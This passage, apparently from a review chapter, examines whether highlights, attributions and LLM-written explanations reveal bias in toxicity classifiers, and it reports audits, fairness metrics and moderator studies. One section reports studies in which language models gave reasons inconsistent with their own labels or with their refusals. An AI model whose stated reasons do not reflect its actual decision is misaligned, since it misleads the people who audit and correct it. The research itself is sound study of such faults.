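Jacovi and Goldberg think it is unproductive to argue over whether attention is simply faithful or not. Every highlight simplifies, so a determined researcher will always find a case where it fails. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. The HateXplain results fit this approach. Attention was about as comprehensive as LIME for plain BERT, but its sufficiency was far worse than LIME's for supervised BERT (0.160 against 0.004). A developer who wants to display attention should therefore test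 its faithfulness on the classifier in use, and again after retraining.

Some models try to avoid the problem by passing only selected words to the part that predicts the label, as Lei and colleagues did with beer reviews. DeYoung and colleagues treat such highlights as faithful by construction, because the predicting part never sees the other words. But the part that selects the words reads the whole text, so it could learn to pass on "idiot" only when "gay" is also present. The highlight would then omit "gay", the word that made the difference. Jacovi and Goldberg advise testing claims of built-in interpretability like any other claims.

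### Reasons that a language model writes

A large language model can explain its verdict in its own words. Deletion tests can check the words it quotes, but not a sentence it writes about an implied stereotype. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, therefore tested whether models were consistent with the reasons they gave.

One study gave four open models posts from five datasets, including HateXplain. Each model first judged whether a post was toxic and listed its reasons. The researchers then showed the model its list and asked whether the verdict needed any more reasons. Finally, if the verdict was "toxic", they asked whether each reason was enough by itself. If it was "non-toxic", they left out one reason at a time and asked whether the rest were enough.

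The first answers usually looked sensible, but the follow-up answers often contradicted them. The largest model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, confirmed its full list in more than 90% of cases. The 8-billion-parameter Llama answered that no more reasons were needed for about 40% to 60% of posts, yet it added some for at least 80%. Ministral, a model of similar size, marked its own list as complete only three times across all five datasets. Scores for whether single reasons were enough, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged on HateXplain posts from 0.036 for Ministral to 0.372 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The largest model scored only 0.115.

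In that last test, Mothilal and colleagues make the doubtful assumption that any one reason for calling a post toxic should be sufficient. For "Catholics can't be trusted to follow a recipe", a model might reasonably list the mention of a religious group and the claim that its members are untrustworthy. Neither reason alone makes the post hate speech, so a model that says one of them isn't sufficient may be right. Some failures also seem to come from trouble following the question, since the smaller models often just repeated their verdict. All four models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

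Other studies found explanations that fit poorly with the labels. *SMARTER* (2025) includes a HateXplain post that Llama labelled normal after explaining that it used "queer" to demean gay people and met the definition of hate speech. *Policy Over Purpose* compared different models' explanations of tweets containing reclaimed slurs. The explanations were very similar (an average similarity of 0.915, where 1 is identical) even where the models' labels differed. If the reasons are nearly the same, they can't explain why the labels differ. However, the similarity measure may give high scores to any two texts on the same subject, including texts that differ only in a decisive word such as "reclaimed" or "derogatory".

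*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found a related problem when GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek declined to repeat passages from Wikipedia. The models cited length, content policy, misinformation or legal risk, but did not give consistent reasons for similar passages. The researchers treat these reasons as language the models learned to use when refusing, and do not assume that they describe the actual decision. Because the study concerns refusals, it is only indirect evidence about toxicity labels.

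Inconsistent explanations are a warning sign, but consistency doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. A model might cite "idiot" every time, and keep giving that reason when questioned, while its verdict depended partly on "gay". To check, an operator can resubmit the comment with "tall" in place of "gay", repeating the test if the answers vary. If the model calls the first version toxic and the second harmless, and neither explanation mentions the neighbour's sexuality, the explanations omit something that affected the verdict.

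## Using spans to find bias

A classifier has unintended bias if it makes more mistakes on posts that mention a particular group or are written by its members. Researchers often suggest that highlights help people find such bias. For example, a developer who sees "gay" highlighted in a harmless comment has a good idea of what went wrong. How often this works depends on the kind of bias. The two best-documented kinds are false alarms on the names of groups and on African American English.

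### False alarms on group names

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a classifier that Jigsaw had trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man" because the training data contained too few harmless uses of "gay" for the classifier to learn that the word itself isn't toxic. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test data, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005).

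To measure the bias, the researchers listed 51 identity terms and put them into sentence templates, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]". This gave them 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appeared in the same templates, so any difference in error rates had to come from the terms. They compared each term's false positive rate with the overall rate and added up the differences:

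$$\sum_{t} \lvert \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_t \rvert.$$

They then retrained the classifier with 4,620 extra passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to supply harmless uses of the affected terms. The total fell from 74.13 to 52.94, while adding the same number of random passages instead gave a total of 77.72. AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed.

For one classifier, each term can add at most 1 to the total, so a total of 74 for 51 terms must cover more than one classifier. The researchers trained each version ten times. If the totals cover all ten runs, the average difference per term fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10, so most of the bias remained.

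The harm depends on how a site uses the scores. If software deletes everything above a threshold, harmless comments about gay people disappear. But Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators check the highest-scoring comments first and publish the harmless ones, those comments may appear sooner than others.

### False alarms on a dialect

African American English is a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. For example, "be" in "She be making lasagne on Sundays" indicates a habit. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that features of the dialect were associated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on those datasets learned this pattern and were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in the dialect or by people who identified themselves as African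 American. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a team led by Davidson trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets in 2019 and found racial bias in all five.

Part of the problem lies in the labels. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate posts in the dialect as more racist, but that annotators' race made no difference to these ratings.

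Researchers usually have to estimate a tweet's dialect. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) uses a model built from 60 million tweets to estimate the probability that a tweet is in African American English. The model makes mistakes, so some tweets counted as false alarms on the dialect may not be in it.

### Measuring bias with AUC

An ordinary AUC can hide bias against a group. Imagine that a classifier gives eight comments these scores:

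| | Mentions gay people | Doesn't mention gay people |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.95, 0.90 | 0.85, 0.70 |
| Harmless | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.10 |

The toxic comment scores higher than the harmless one in 15 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.94. But the harmless comments about gay people score far higher than the other harmless comments, and one of them outscores a toxic comment.

Mathew and colleagues therefore use three measures that Borkan and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each is an AUC for a different selection of toxic and harmless posts:

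| Measure | Toxic posts | Harmless posts | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Mention the group | Mention the group | Confusion between toxic and harmless posts about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Don't mention it | Mention it | False alarms on posts about the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Mention it | Don't mention it | Missed abuse of the group |

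In the example, only BPSN AUC shows the bias. Subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC are both 1. For BPSN AUC, each toxic comment (scored 0.85 or 0.70) is paired with each non-toxic comment (scored 0.80 or 0.60). The toxic comment scores higher in three of the four pairs, so BPSN AUC is 0.75.

To summarise a measure over several groups, Mathew and colleagues use a power mean:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} m_s^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p = -5,$$

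where $N$ is the number of groups and $m_s$ the AUC for group $s$. The negative exponent gives the worst groups the most influence. If three groups have AUCs of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the ordinary average is 0.80. Raising them to the power of −5 gives 1.69, 1.69 and 12.86, which average 5.42, and $5.42^{-1/5}$ is about 0.71. A developer therefore can't make up for poor results on one group with good results on the others.

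Even a combined subgroup AUC can hide differences between groups. The best classifier in the HateXplain paper scores about 0.8 on this measure, but only about 0.7 for posts about Asian people.

### Gaps in newer models

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) measured error gaps in BERT and several newer language models. One of its datasets was Civil Comments, from which it used comments that mention Black or white people, women or men, or Christians, Muslims or Jews. It left out comments with slurs or other insulting names for groups, since those can be good evidence of toxicity.

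For each model, they measured how far each group's error rate was from the average across groups, then added these distances. With two groups, the total is the gap between their error rates. The table gives totals in percentage points.

| Model | Race, false alarms | Race, missed toxic comments | Religion, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on these comments | 0.50 | 10.04 | 5.77 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 11.03 | 10.54 | 36.81 |
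| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 7.13 | 13.25 | 21.07 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 8.18 | 4.65 | 42.05 |

The distances above an average must add up to the same total as the distances below it, so with three religions the largest distance is always half the overall total. For the larger Qwen3, one religion's false alarm rate was therefore 21 points from the average. The table doesn't show that newer models are more biased in general, because the language models were given only an instruction, whereas BERT was trained on thousands of labelled comments. All of these models are also far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

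In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) built a toxicity classifier on ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT. Its BPSN AUC was 0.905 and its BNSP AUC was 0.970, so it was still more prone to flagging harmless comments that mention a group than to missing abuse of that group.

### An audit step by step

A developer who suspects this kind of bias could look for it as follows.

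1. Collect the classifier's false positives.
2. Compute attributions for each comment.
3. Add up the attributions for each word across all the comments.
4. Compare the words that come out on top with gold spans. A word that raises scores a lot but that annotators rarely mark is suspect.
5. Swap the suspect word for a neutral one and run the classifier again.
6. Correct the classifier and test it on new comments.

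Suppose the first four steps give these results:

| Word | False positives containing it | Average attribution | Total | How often annotators mark it in toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stupid" | 60 | 0.35 | 21 | 92% |
| "gay" | 40 | 0.45 | 18 | 8% |
| "you" | 250 | 0.02 | 5 | 3% |
| "killer" | 12 | 0.30 | 3.6 | 5% |

"You" has a higher total than "killer" only because it is so common, so the developer also needs the average. "Stupid" has the highest total, but annotators usually mark it too, so the classifier is right to treat it as a warning sign, though it goes wrong on harmless uses such as "I felt so stupid". Annotators seldom mark "gay" or "killer", so the classifier probably shouldn't rely on either. The mistake on "killer" is an ordinary error, but the one on "gay" affects a particular group.

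The swap then checks whether the attribution was right. If the score falls sharply when "tall" replaces "gay", the word "gay" was raising it. Swapping in "straight" instead tests whether the classifier treats one sexual orientation worse than another. The developer has to skip comments where the swap makes nonsense, as in "tall marriage".

He should make the same swaps in toxic comments, whose scores should stay high. He should run the final test on comments that weren't used to choose the correction, and calculate both BPSN and BNSP AUC, because a correction that reduces false alarms can easily make the classifier miss more abuse.

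### Checking the annotations too

The audit assumes that the labels are right. If annotators labelled a harmless post in African American English as offensive, a flag on that post counts as correct and is left out of the false positives. The developer could have a sample of posts in that dialect labelled again. *Annotators with Attitudes* suggests recruiting annotators who speak the dialect, or at least telling annotators that its features aren't toxic in themselves.

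Gold spans can also be biased. Some teams in the SemEval competition noticed bias in how annotators had marked racial and ethnic terms. Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs (2021), in *HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, give an example of what a tagger can learn from such data. They took a comment that begins "Black folks built this nation" and goes on to criticise white people, then swapped "black" and "white" and replaced "Mexican" with "American". Their tagger marked "black" as toxic in both versions and "white" in neither. It marked "immigrants" after "Mexican" but not after "American".

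Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs blame the data, including the text from which BERT-like models first learn language. They think the competition data contains more racist comments about some groups than others. If annotators mark "black" as part of many racist phrases, each mark may be reasonable, but the tagger still learns that the word is toxic.

To find out whether the annotators are at fault, a researcher could count how often they marked each group's name and read the comments where they marked only the name. A stricter test would give one set of annotators the original comments and another set the same comments with the group names swapped. If one set marks "black" and the other leaves "white" unmarked in the same sentence, the bias comes from the annotators. Typed spans reduce the problem because annotators can label a group's name as the target without marking it as toxic.

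### The argument for highlights

The case for using highlights to remove bias rests on four premises:

- bias takes the form of reliance on particular words;
- attributions reveal that reliance;
- a person who sees it recognises it as improper;
- developers can then correct it.

If one of them fails, the highlights may still be informative, but they won't lead to a fairer classifier.

### Does bias sit in particular words?

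Marked words work well for revealing false alarms on group names, but they often miss dialect bias because dialect features are spread over a whole post. Suppose a harmless comment has eight features of African American English, and each adds 0.08 to a starting score of 0.10. The comment scores 0.74 and the classifier flags it, but with a highlighting threshold of 0.25, no word is coloured. Colouring the top few words wouldn't help much, since all eight features contribute equally and the choice would be arbitrary. Swapping one word wouldn't test for the bias, so the developer would have to rewrite the comment in another dialect.

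Some false alarms on the dialect do come from single words. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) describes tweets that a classifier flagged for swear words used neutrally. In one pattern, speakers add "ass" to a possessive to refer to a person, so "his ass" means "him". In another, they use a reclaimed slur where others would say "guys". Highlighting would probably mark these words, but a reviewer who didn't know the dialect might agree with the classifier.

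Highlights are less useful for finding missed abuse, because a moderator sees none on a comment that the classifier never flagged. A developer can still compute attributions for that comment, but the attributions won't identify a hostile meaning that the classifier failed to recognise. Wang and colleagues found that BERT's racial gap was only half a point for false positives but 10 points for missed toxic comments. An audit that started from false positives would have overlooked most of the racial bias in that classifier.

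### Do attributions reveal the reliance?

Wang and colleagues tested this on a large scale. For each comment, they replaced the words for one group with words for another and recorded how much the probability of the predicted label changed. They call the change individual unfairness. If "toxic" has a probability of 0.80 for a comment about Black people and 0.70 for the same comment about white people, individual unfairness is 0.10.

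They then computed attributions for the original comment with 16 variants of the usual methods and took the largest value on any group word, whether positive or negative. A useful method should give high values where the swap changes the probability a lot. The table shows the correlation for comments about race.

| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Word deletion, ignoring direction | 0.66 | 0.26 |
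| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, ignoring direction | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Gradient times input, ignoring direction | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Gradient times input, with direction | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| SHAP, estimated from samples | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Versions that ignore direction measure how much a word matters but not whether it raised or lowered the probability. They generally did better, perhaps because methods often get the direction wrong.

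The researchers conclude that attributions can effectively detect biased predictions. That is reasonable for BERT if the developer chooses the right method, since a correlation of 0.66 means the attributions account for about 44% of the variation in individual unfairness. For Qwen3, the best correlation is 0.32, which accounts for only about 10%. More faithful methods weren't reliably better at finding bias, so a developer can't choose a method by its comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores.

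The success of word deletion is also less impressive because deletion is bound to be related to individual unfairness, which measures the effect of replacing a group word with another rather than removing it. A developer who already has a list of group words could swap them instead, which takes one extra run for each alternative group, while deletion takes one for each word in the comment.

Attributions would be more valuable if they revealed words that nobody had thought to list. Wang and colleagues came closest to testing this when they computed attributions only for a few pronouns, such as "he" and "her", but measured unfairness with 222 words per gender. The results hardly changed. However, pronouns are the most obvious gendered words, so this is weak evidence that attributions can find unexpected ones.

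The classifier's confidence might also explain the correlations. When a model is almost certain of its answer, small changes to the text barely affect the probability, so gradients and individual unfairness are both low, while both can be high when it is undecided. A large gradient on "Black" might therefore reflect the model's uncertainty about the text more than a special reliance on that word. The researchers tried dividing the attributions by their overall size, which would remove much of this effect, and found that raw scores worked best. Comparing the attributions with confidence alone would show how much they add.

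### Can a reviewer tell that the reliance is improper?

A rationale for hate speech often has to include the targeted group's name, so a highlighted name isn't necessarily an error. A highlight on "Catholics" in "Catholics eat fish on Fridays" does reveal a fault, because the comment isn't hateful. The reviewer therefore has to judge the comment before the highlight, which is easier when auditing known false positives than when reviewing new flags.

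In 2022, Balkir and colleagues proposed giving each word two scores instead of one, for necessity and sufficiency. A word is necessary if changing it usually removes the flag, and sufficient if the flag usually remains when the other words change. Sufficiency here describes a word's effect in many different texts, unlike the faithfulness measure of the same name. They found that different combinations of the two scores for identity terms were associated with different kinds of false positives.

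When a classifier flags "No immigrant deserves to die", an ordinary highlight on "immigrant" doesn't show whether the word is sufficient for the flag or only necessary. If the classifier also flags "An immigrant opened a bakery", the word is close to sufficient, and the classifier needs more harmless examples of it. If the classifier passes both the bakery comment and "No plant deserves to die", the word is necessary but not sufficient. The classifier is then reacting to the group together with "die", and more examples with negation would probably help more.

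Wang and colleagues ran a small study in which six annotators saw highlights for 48 comments about race that the models had classified correctly, and rated how far each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with individual unfairness when the highlights came from word deletion without direction, 0.40 with attention, and −0.08 with the directed version of gradient times input. The annotators found the highlights from gradient times input without direction easiest to interpret, but the correlation for these was only 0.12.

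The annotators never rated bias without a highlight, so the study can't show how much the highlights helped. It also left out wrong predictions, which an audit would examine first.

Wang and colleagues tested whether language models could review predictions for bias. They asked two models whether each of Qwen3's 4,000 predictions on comments about race had relied on stereotypes. They also asked the models to pick the five most influential words, and treated a prediction as biased if the list included a group word. For comparison, they flagged the half of the predictions with the largest gradients on group words. A good method should flag predictions with high individual unfairness, given here in percentage points.

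| Reviewer | Predictions flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, asked directly | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3, picking five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, asked directly | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, picking five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradients | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

When prompted directly, Qwen3 flagged few of its own predictions, and those it flagged were much less unfair than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, did better, but gradients did far better than both. The comparison isn't quite even, because gradients come from inside the model under review, while the language models received only text. If gradients mostly track confidence, that also explains part of their advantage. Stronger language models might do better too, though no model can determine from the text alone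 how the score would change after a swap.

### Can developers correct it?

A direct way to correct reliance on group names is to penalise it during training. In 2020, Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT with a penalty for large attributions on group names, so that the classifier would learn more from the surrounding words. This reduced false positives on texts from a different source, and performance on the original kind of text stayed the same or improved.

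Wang and colleagues tested such penalties with several attribution methods. As in rationale supervision, they added the penalty to the ordinary loss, but this penalty was the average attribution on group words, so it trained the classifier to rely less on those words instead of more. The penalties consistently narrowed the gaps in missed toxic comments, usually with little loss of accuracy, but their effect on the gaps in false alarms was less consistent. When they used integrated gradients to reduce BERT's racial bias, one version cut the gap in missed toxic comments from 8.9 points to 2.1, but both versions they tried raised the gap in false alarms from 1.0 point to above 3.

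Removing a classifier's reliance on group names altogether can also make it worse at recognising hate speech. Mehra and colleagues hid the names of targeted groups in HateXplain's training posts so that BERT would have to judge by context. They describe this in their abstract as an improvement in bias, but when the weight on rationales was kept the same, subgroup AUC fell from 0.761 to 0.730 and BPSN AUC from 0.713 to 0.703. Only BNSP AUC rose, from 0.792 to 0.803. They suggest, convincingly, that the scores fell because a classifier that never sees group names in training can't learn that "We must get rid of them" is hateful about Muslims but harmless about mosquitoes.

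Training on human rationales is a less direct approach, since annotators often mark group names in hateful posts. Mathew and colleagues say this training reduced bias on all their measures. The first four rows of the table are from their work, and the last two are from Mehra and colleagues, who varied the weight of the rationales in training.

| Classifier | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
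| Recurrent network | 0.653 | 0.662 | 0.668 |
| Recurrent network with rationales | 0.691 | 0.636 | 0.674 |
| BERT | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 |
| BERT with rationales, weight 100 | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 |
| BERT with rationales, weight 0.001 | 0.814 | 0.764 | 0.790 |
| BERT with rationales, weight 100, second team | 0.761 | 0.713 | 0.792 |

BERT improved on all three measures in the original experiment. The recurrent network's BPSN AUC, the measure that matters most for false alarms on group names, fell from 0.662 to 0.636, which contradicts the general claim.

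Mehra's results cast doubt on the gain for BERT as well. With the rationales weighted as in the original experiment, Mehra's subgroup AUC was 0.761, almost the same as Mathew and colleagues report for BERT without rationales. Mehra's best subgroup and BPSN scores came from a weight of 0.001, at which the rationales can hardly have had any effect. Tchuente Mondjo reports higher scores than either of Mathew's recurrent networks (0.734, 0.724 and 0.706), but did not test the new network without rationales, so the gain may come from its different design.

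Rationale supervision may still have a small benefit. HateXplain's method spreads attention evenly over harmless posts, which could discourage a classifier from focusing on group names in them. But existing results are too inconsistent to show that rationale supervision reduces bias.

Dialect bias needs a different correction because there is no short list of words to penalise. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) used adversarial training, in which a classifier learns to detect toxicity while making it hard for a second component to predict the dialect from the classifier's internal representation of the text. This substantially reduced false positives on African American English with little effect on overall performance, and it did not require highlights.

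### Choosing between corrected classifiers

A correction can improve one measure of bias and worsen another. Wang and colleagues trained BERT on extra copies of comments with the group names swapped, a common method that doesn't use attributions. Individual unfairness for race, which measures how much predictions change when one group's name replaces another's, fell from 3.17 points to 0.50. This is expected, since the training makes the same kind of swap as the test. But the racial gap in false alarms grew from 0.50 points to 5.88, and the gap in missed toxic comments grew from 10.04 to 18.45. These gaps are measured on real comments, which differ in more than the group's name.

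Ranjbar and colleagues found a trade-off between false alarms and missed abuse when they corrected a finished classifier by adjusting groups of its learned features, without using marked spans. The correction raised BPSN AUC, which reflects false alarms, from 0.905 to 0.934, but lowered BNSP AUC, which reflects missed abuse, from 0.970 to 0.951.

A sentence in the prompt can have a large effect on a language model. When Wang and colleagues told models not to rely on stereotypes about religion, the total difference in false alarms between religions fell from 21.07 points to 4.67 for the smaller Qwen3, but only from 42.05 to 28.60 for the larger one.

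Training can also stop highlighted words from revealing bias. After Wang and colleagues penalised attention on group words, attention became much worse at identifying the remaining biased predictions. Word deletion and most of the gradient methods that ignore direction still worked. A developer who has used one attribution method to correct a classifier should therefore check the result with another method or with swaps.

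Wang and colleagues tested whether the fairest of several corrected versions of a model can be found by picking the one with the lowest attributions on group words. They compared seven versions of BERT and four of Qwen3. No attribution method ranked the versions as reliably as measuring individual unfairness directly on a few hundred separate comments, which often took fewer resources too. For Qwen3, the direct measurement ranked all four versions correctly. The researchers suggest that corrections change the attributions themselves, so values from different versions aren't comparable.

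Neither approach could predict which version would have the smallest gaps in error rates between groups. Even the gaps measured on the separate comments predicted this no better than chance. Those samples had only 500 comments each for race and gender and 200 for religion, and each error rate is based on only the harmless or only the toxic comments about one group. A developer who wants to compare false alarm rates will need many more labelled comments about each group.

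## Whether highlights help moderators catch errors

Moderators decide about one comment at a time, so they can't average a classifier's results over thousands of comments as a developer can. Researchers who build span-finding software usually have moderators in mind. Salemi and colleagues write that moderators find it hard to interpret a label for a whole post, and *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* describes a pressing need for software that marks the toxic words for them. *Overview of the HASOC Subtrack at FIRE 2023* (2023), which covers a later competition on explicitly hateful English posts, ends with the organisers' belief that the competing systems can help moderators.

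Highlights could assist her by making her faster, by making her decisions more accurate overall, or by helping her reject a flag when the classifier is wrong. These are separate benefits. If $p$ is the share of flags that are right, $k$ the share of right flags she upholds and $r$ the share of wrong flags she rejects, her accuracy is

$$A = pk + (1-p)r.$$

Suppose a moderator reviews 100 flags, 80 of which are right. Without highlights, she upholds 72 of the right flags and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so she decides 82 correctly. With highlights, she might reject 14 of the wrong flags but uphold only 68 of the right ones. She would still decide 82 correctly, so her overall accuracy would not reflect the change. If she upheld every flag without reading, she would decide 80 correctly in almost no time. Faster decisions at similar accuracy therefore don't show that she is checking the flags.

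### A classifier that was usually wrong

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested highlights on 480 crowd workers. Each worker read 48 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and guessed what share of other people had found each one toxic: less than a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. The researchers scored the guesses against 54 ratings they had already collected for each comment, and paid five cents for each correct guess.

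The classifier normally picks the correct quarter for 86% of comments. Here the researchers chose comments so that it would be right only half the time, and after they collected new ratings, it was right on 37.5%. They wanted a sample with many mistakes because an explanation is useful only if it lets people correct the classifier's mistakes more often than they reject its correct answers. With few mistakes in the sample, people could have raised their scores by trusting the classifier more. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the classifier was not entirely reliable.

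The highlights came from a model that predicts from selected words alone, like the one for beer reviews. Its training encouraged it to select everything toxic, and it tends to highlight nothing when it classifies a comment as harmless. The researchers also tried a version that marked only the most toxic passage and another that marked words from a learned list, regardless of context. Each of six groups had 80 participants.

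| Help shown | Accuracy | Agreement with classifier | Toxic comments missed | False alarms | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.544 | 0.432 | 0.276 | 0.179 | 10.16 |
| Highlights only | 0.514 | 0.436 | 0.353 | 0.133 | 9.75 |
| Prediction only | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.315 | 0.160 | 11.87 |
| Prediction and highlights | 0.524 | 0.533 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 9.95 |
| Prediction and one passage | 0.526 | 0.519 | 0.357 | 0.116 | 10.65 |
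| Prediction and listed words | 0.518 | 0.531 | 0.346 | 0.135 | 9.88 |

Seeing the classifier's prediction made participants agree with it more often, whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy rose on the comments it got right and fell on the others. Adding highlights changed neither agreement nor accuracy, and participants relied on a bad classifier just as much with highlights as without them. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in accuracy, so it could have missed a small benefit, but measured accuracy was 0.1 points lower with highlights.

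When the prediction was visible, highlights cut the average time from 11.87 seconds to 9.95. But showing the prediction without highlights had added 1.7 seconds, presumably because people had to reconcile it with their own opinion. Participants with both the prediction and highlights were only 0.2 seconds faster than those with no help. Highlights may be worth adding on a site that already shows moderators a score, but this result is no reason to introduce a score and highlights together to save time.

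### More missed toxicity, fewer false alarms

When participants saw highlights without a prediction, they missed more toxic comments (35.3% instead of 27.6%) but wrongly called fewer harmless comments toxic (13.3% instead of 17.9%). Both differences were statistically significant. When participants could already see a prediction, adding highlights changed both rates in the same directions, but the changes were smaller and not statistically significant.

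Participants weren't simply copying the classifier, whose own false alarm rate was 22.9%. They seem to have become more lenient. Signal detection theory offers a way to check, by separating how well people tell toxic from harmless comments from how ready they are to call anything toxic. It measures the ability to tell them apart as

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of toxic comments that people recognise, $F$ is their false alarm rate, and $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Without help, $H$ was 0.724 and $F$ was 0.179, which gives 1.51. With highlights, the figures were 0.647 and 0.133, which give 1.49. Averages over many people make this approximate, but participants apparently distinguished the comments about equally well and just wanted more evidence before calling one toxic. Raising a classifier's threshold has the same effect.

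Whether greater leniency reduces mistakes depends on how many of the flagged comments are toxic. On the forum in the first section, the classifier flagged 61 comments, and only 12 were toxic. At the error rates in Carton's experiment, a moderator would make about 12 mistakes on those 61 comments without highlights and 11 with them. If 90 of every 100 flagged comments were toxic, she would make about 27 mistakes per 100 without highlights and 33 with them. These figures are rough because half the comments in the experiment were toxic and many had no highlighted words.

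Carton and colleagues think that people concentrated on the highlighted text and didn't consider the rest. In "What a damn mess. Catholics can't be trusted to follow a recipe", if "damn" is highlighted, a moderator might decide that the word is harmless and approve the comment despite its hateful second sentence. The pattern of agreement fits this account. Highlights made participants less likely to agree when the classifier predicted toxicity, because they could see that the marked words were mild. But highlights made them more likely to agree when it predicted that a comment was harmless, because there were few or no marked words to question.

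The researchers also suggest that highlights didn't improve accuracy because most people can already see which words in a comment might offend. The hard part of this task was predicting how many readers would mind, and highlights don't help with that.

Marking words from a simple list did as well as the more elaborate highlights, which the researchers consider good news for anyone building such a tool with few resources. But the comparison wasn't very sensitive, because the classifier predicted that about half the comments were harmless, and all the methods would have marked little or nothing in those.

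### Professional moderators and typed spans

Moderators apply a written policy they know well, so crowd workers guessing other people's opinions are a poor substitute for them. *Explainability and Hate Speech* tested 25 experienced moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 posts from PLEAD, the dataset whose marked phrases are labelled by role: 800 with no explanation, 800 with the general policy text that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with spans labelled by role, such as "target" and "dehumanising comparison". The order varied between moderators, and nobody saw the same post twice.

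Moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average. Typed spans saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, while the policy text made no measurable difference (0.02 seconds, with an uncertainty of 0.32). Reviewing 800 posts takes about four hours, and typed spans would save about 18 minutes of that. This is a small saving for one moderator, but it adds up across a large staff.

The effect varied a lot around the average. With typed spans, nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster, 13 didn't change and three became slower. All three who slowed down had seen the typed spans in their first block. Nearly half the moderators said the posts were unlike the ones they normally review, so they may have needed time to get used to the study's posts. If so, the time saved could be larger in daily use. With the policy text, five moderators sped up and seven slowed down.

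Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly. The researchers hadn't expected a change, because professionals are already accurate. Accuracy is also hard to measure here, since the reference answers came from crowd workers, and a professional who disagrees with them may well be right. Without explanations, individual moderators scored from 73% to 92%. Ninety per cent of the posts were labelled hateful in PLEAD, so a moderator who upheld every flag would have scored 90%, close to the top score.

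The remaining posts in each block of 800 are therefore more informative. Of these, 80 were harmless, to simulate false alarms, and 80 were hateful but had a wrong explanation. Typed spans didn't significantly change accuracy on either group, so moderators didn't save time by upholding many more false alarms. The spans didn't help them reject false alarms either.

The highlights in this experiment were PLEAD's human annotations, apart from the simulated errors, which the researchers edited by hand so that they wouldn't look too obviously wrong. Because the highlights didn't come from a classifier, they couldn't reveal a faulty reason inside one. The researchers used human marks because the best available model for producing typed spans had an F1 of only 53%, and explanations that were wrong half the time would have kept them from measuring the effect of correct ones. Some moderators criticised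 the inaccuracies even though 80% of the explanations were correct. If a tool were wrong half the time, moderators might stop using the explanations and lose the 1.34 seconds they had saved.

### Written reasons for subtle posts

Highlights are least useful for posts that are offensive because of what they imply. Zhang and colleagues tested written explanations on such posts in the experiment with 454 participants mentioned earlier. Of the 30 posts, ten were easy, ten were subtly toxic and ten were harmless but looked toxic. Participants chose one of four actions, from allowing a post to blocking it for everyone. The table gives the percentage of correct choices and the median time per post, which Zhang and colleagues also report in an earlier version of the paper.

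| Explanation | Subtly toxic | Harmless but looks toxic | Easy | All | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 56.0 | 85.4 | 61.8 | 10.6 |
| Targeted group only | 45.9 | 57.7 | 81.5 | 61.7 | 14.6 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 46.5 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 61.8 | 15.0 |
| Written by experts | 51.3 | 63.7 | 84.4 | 66.5 | 14.9 |

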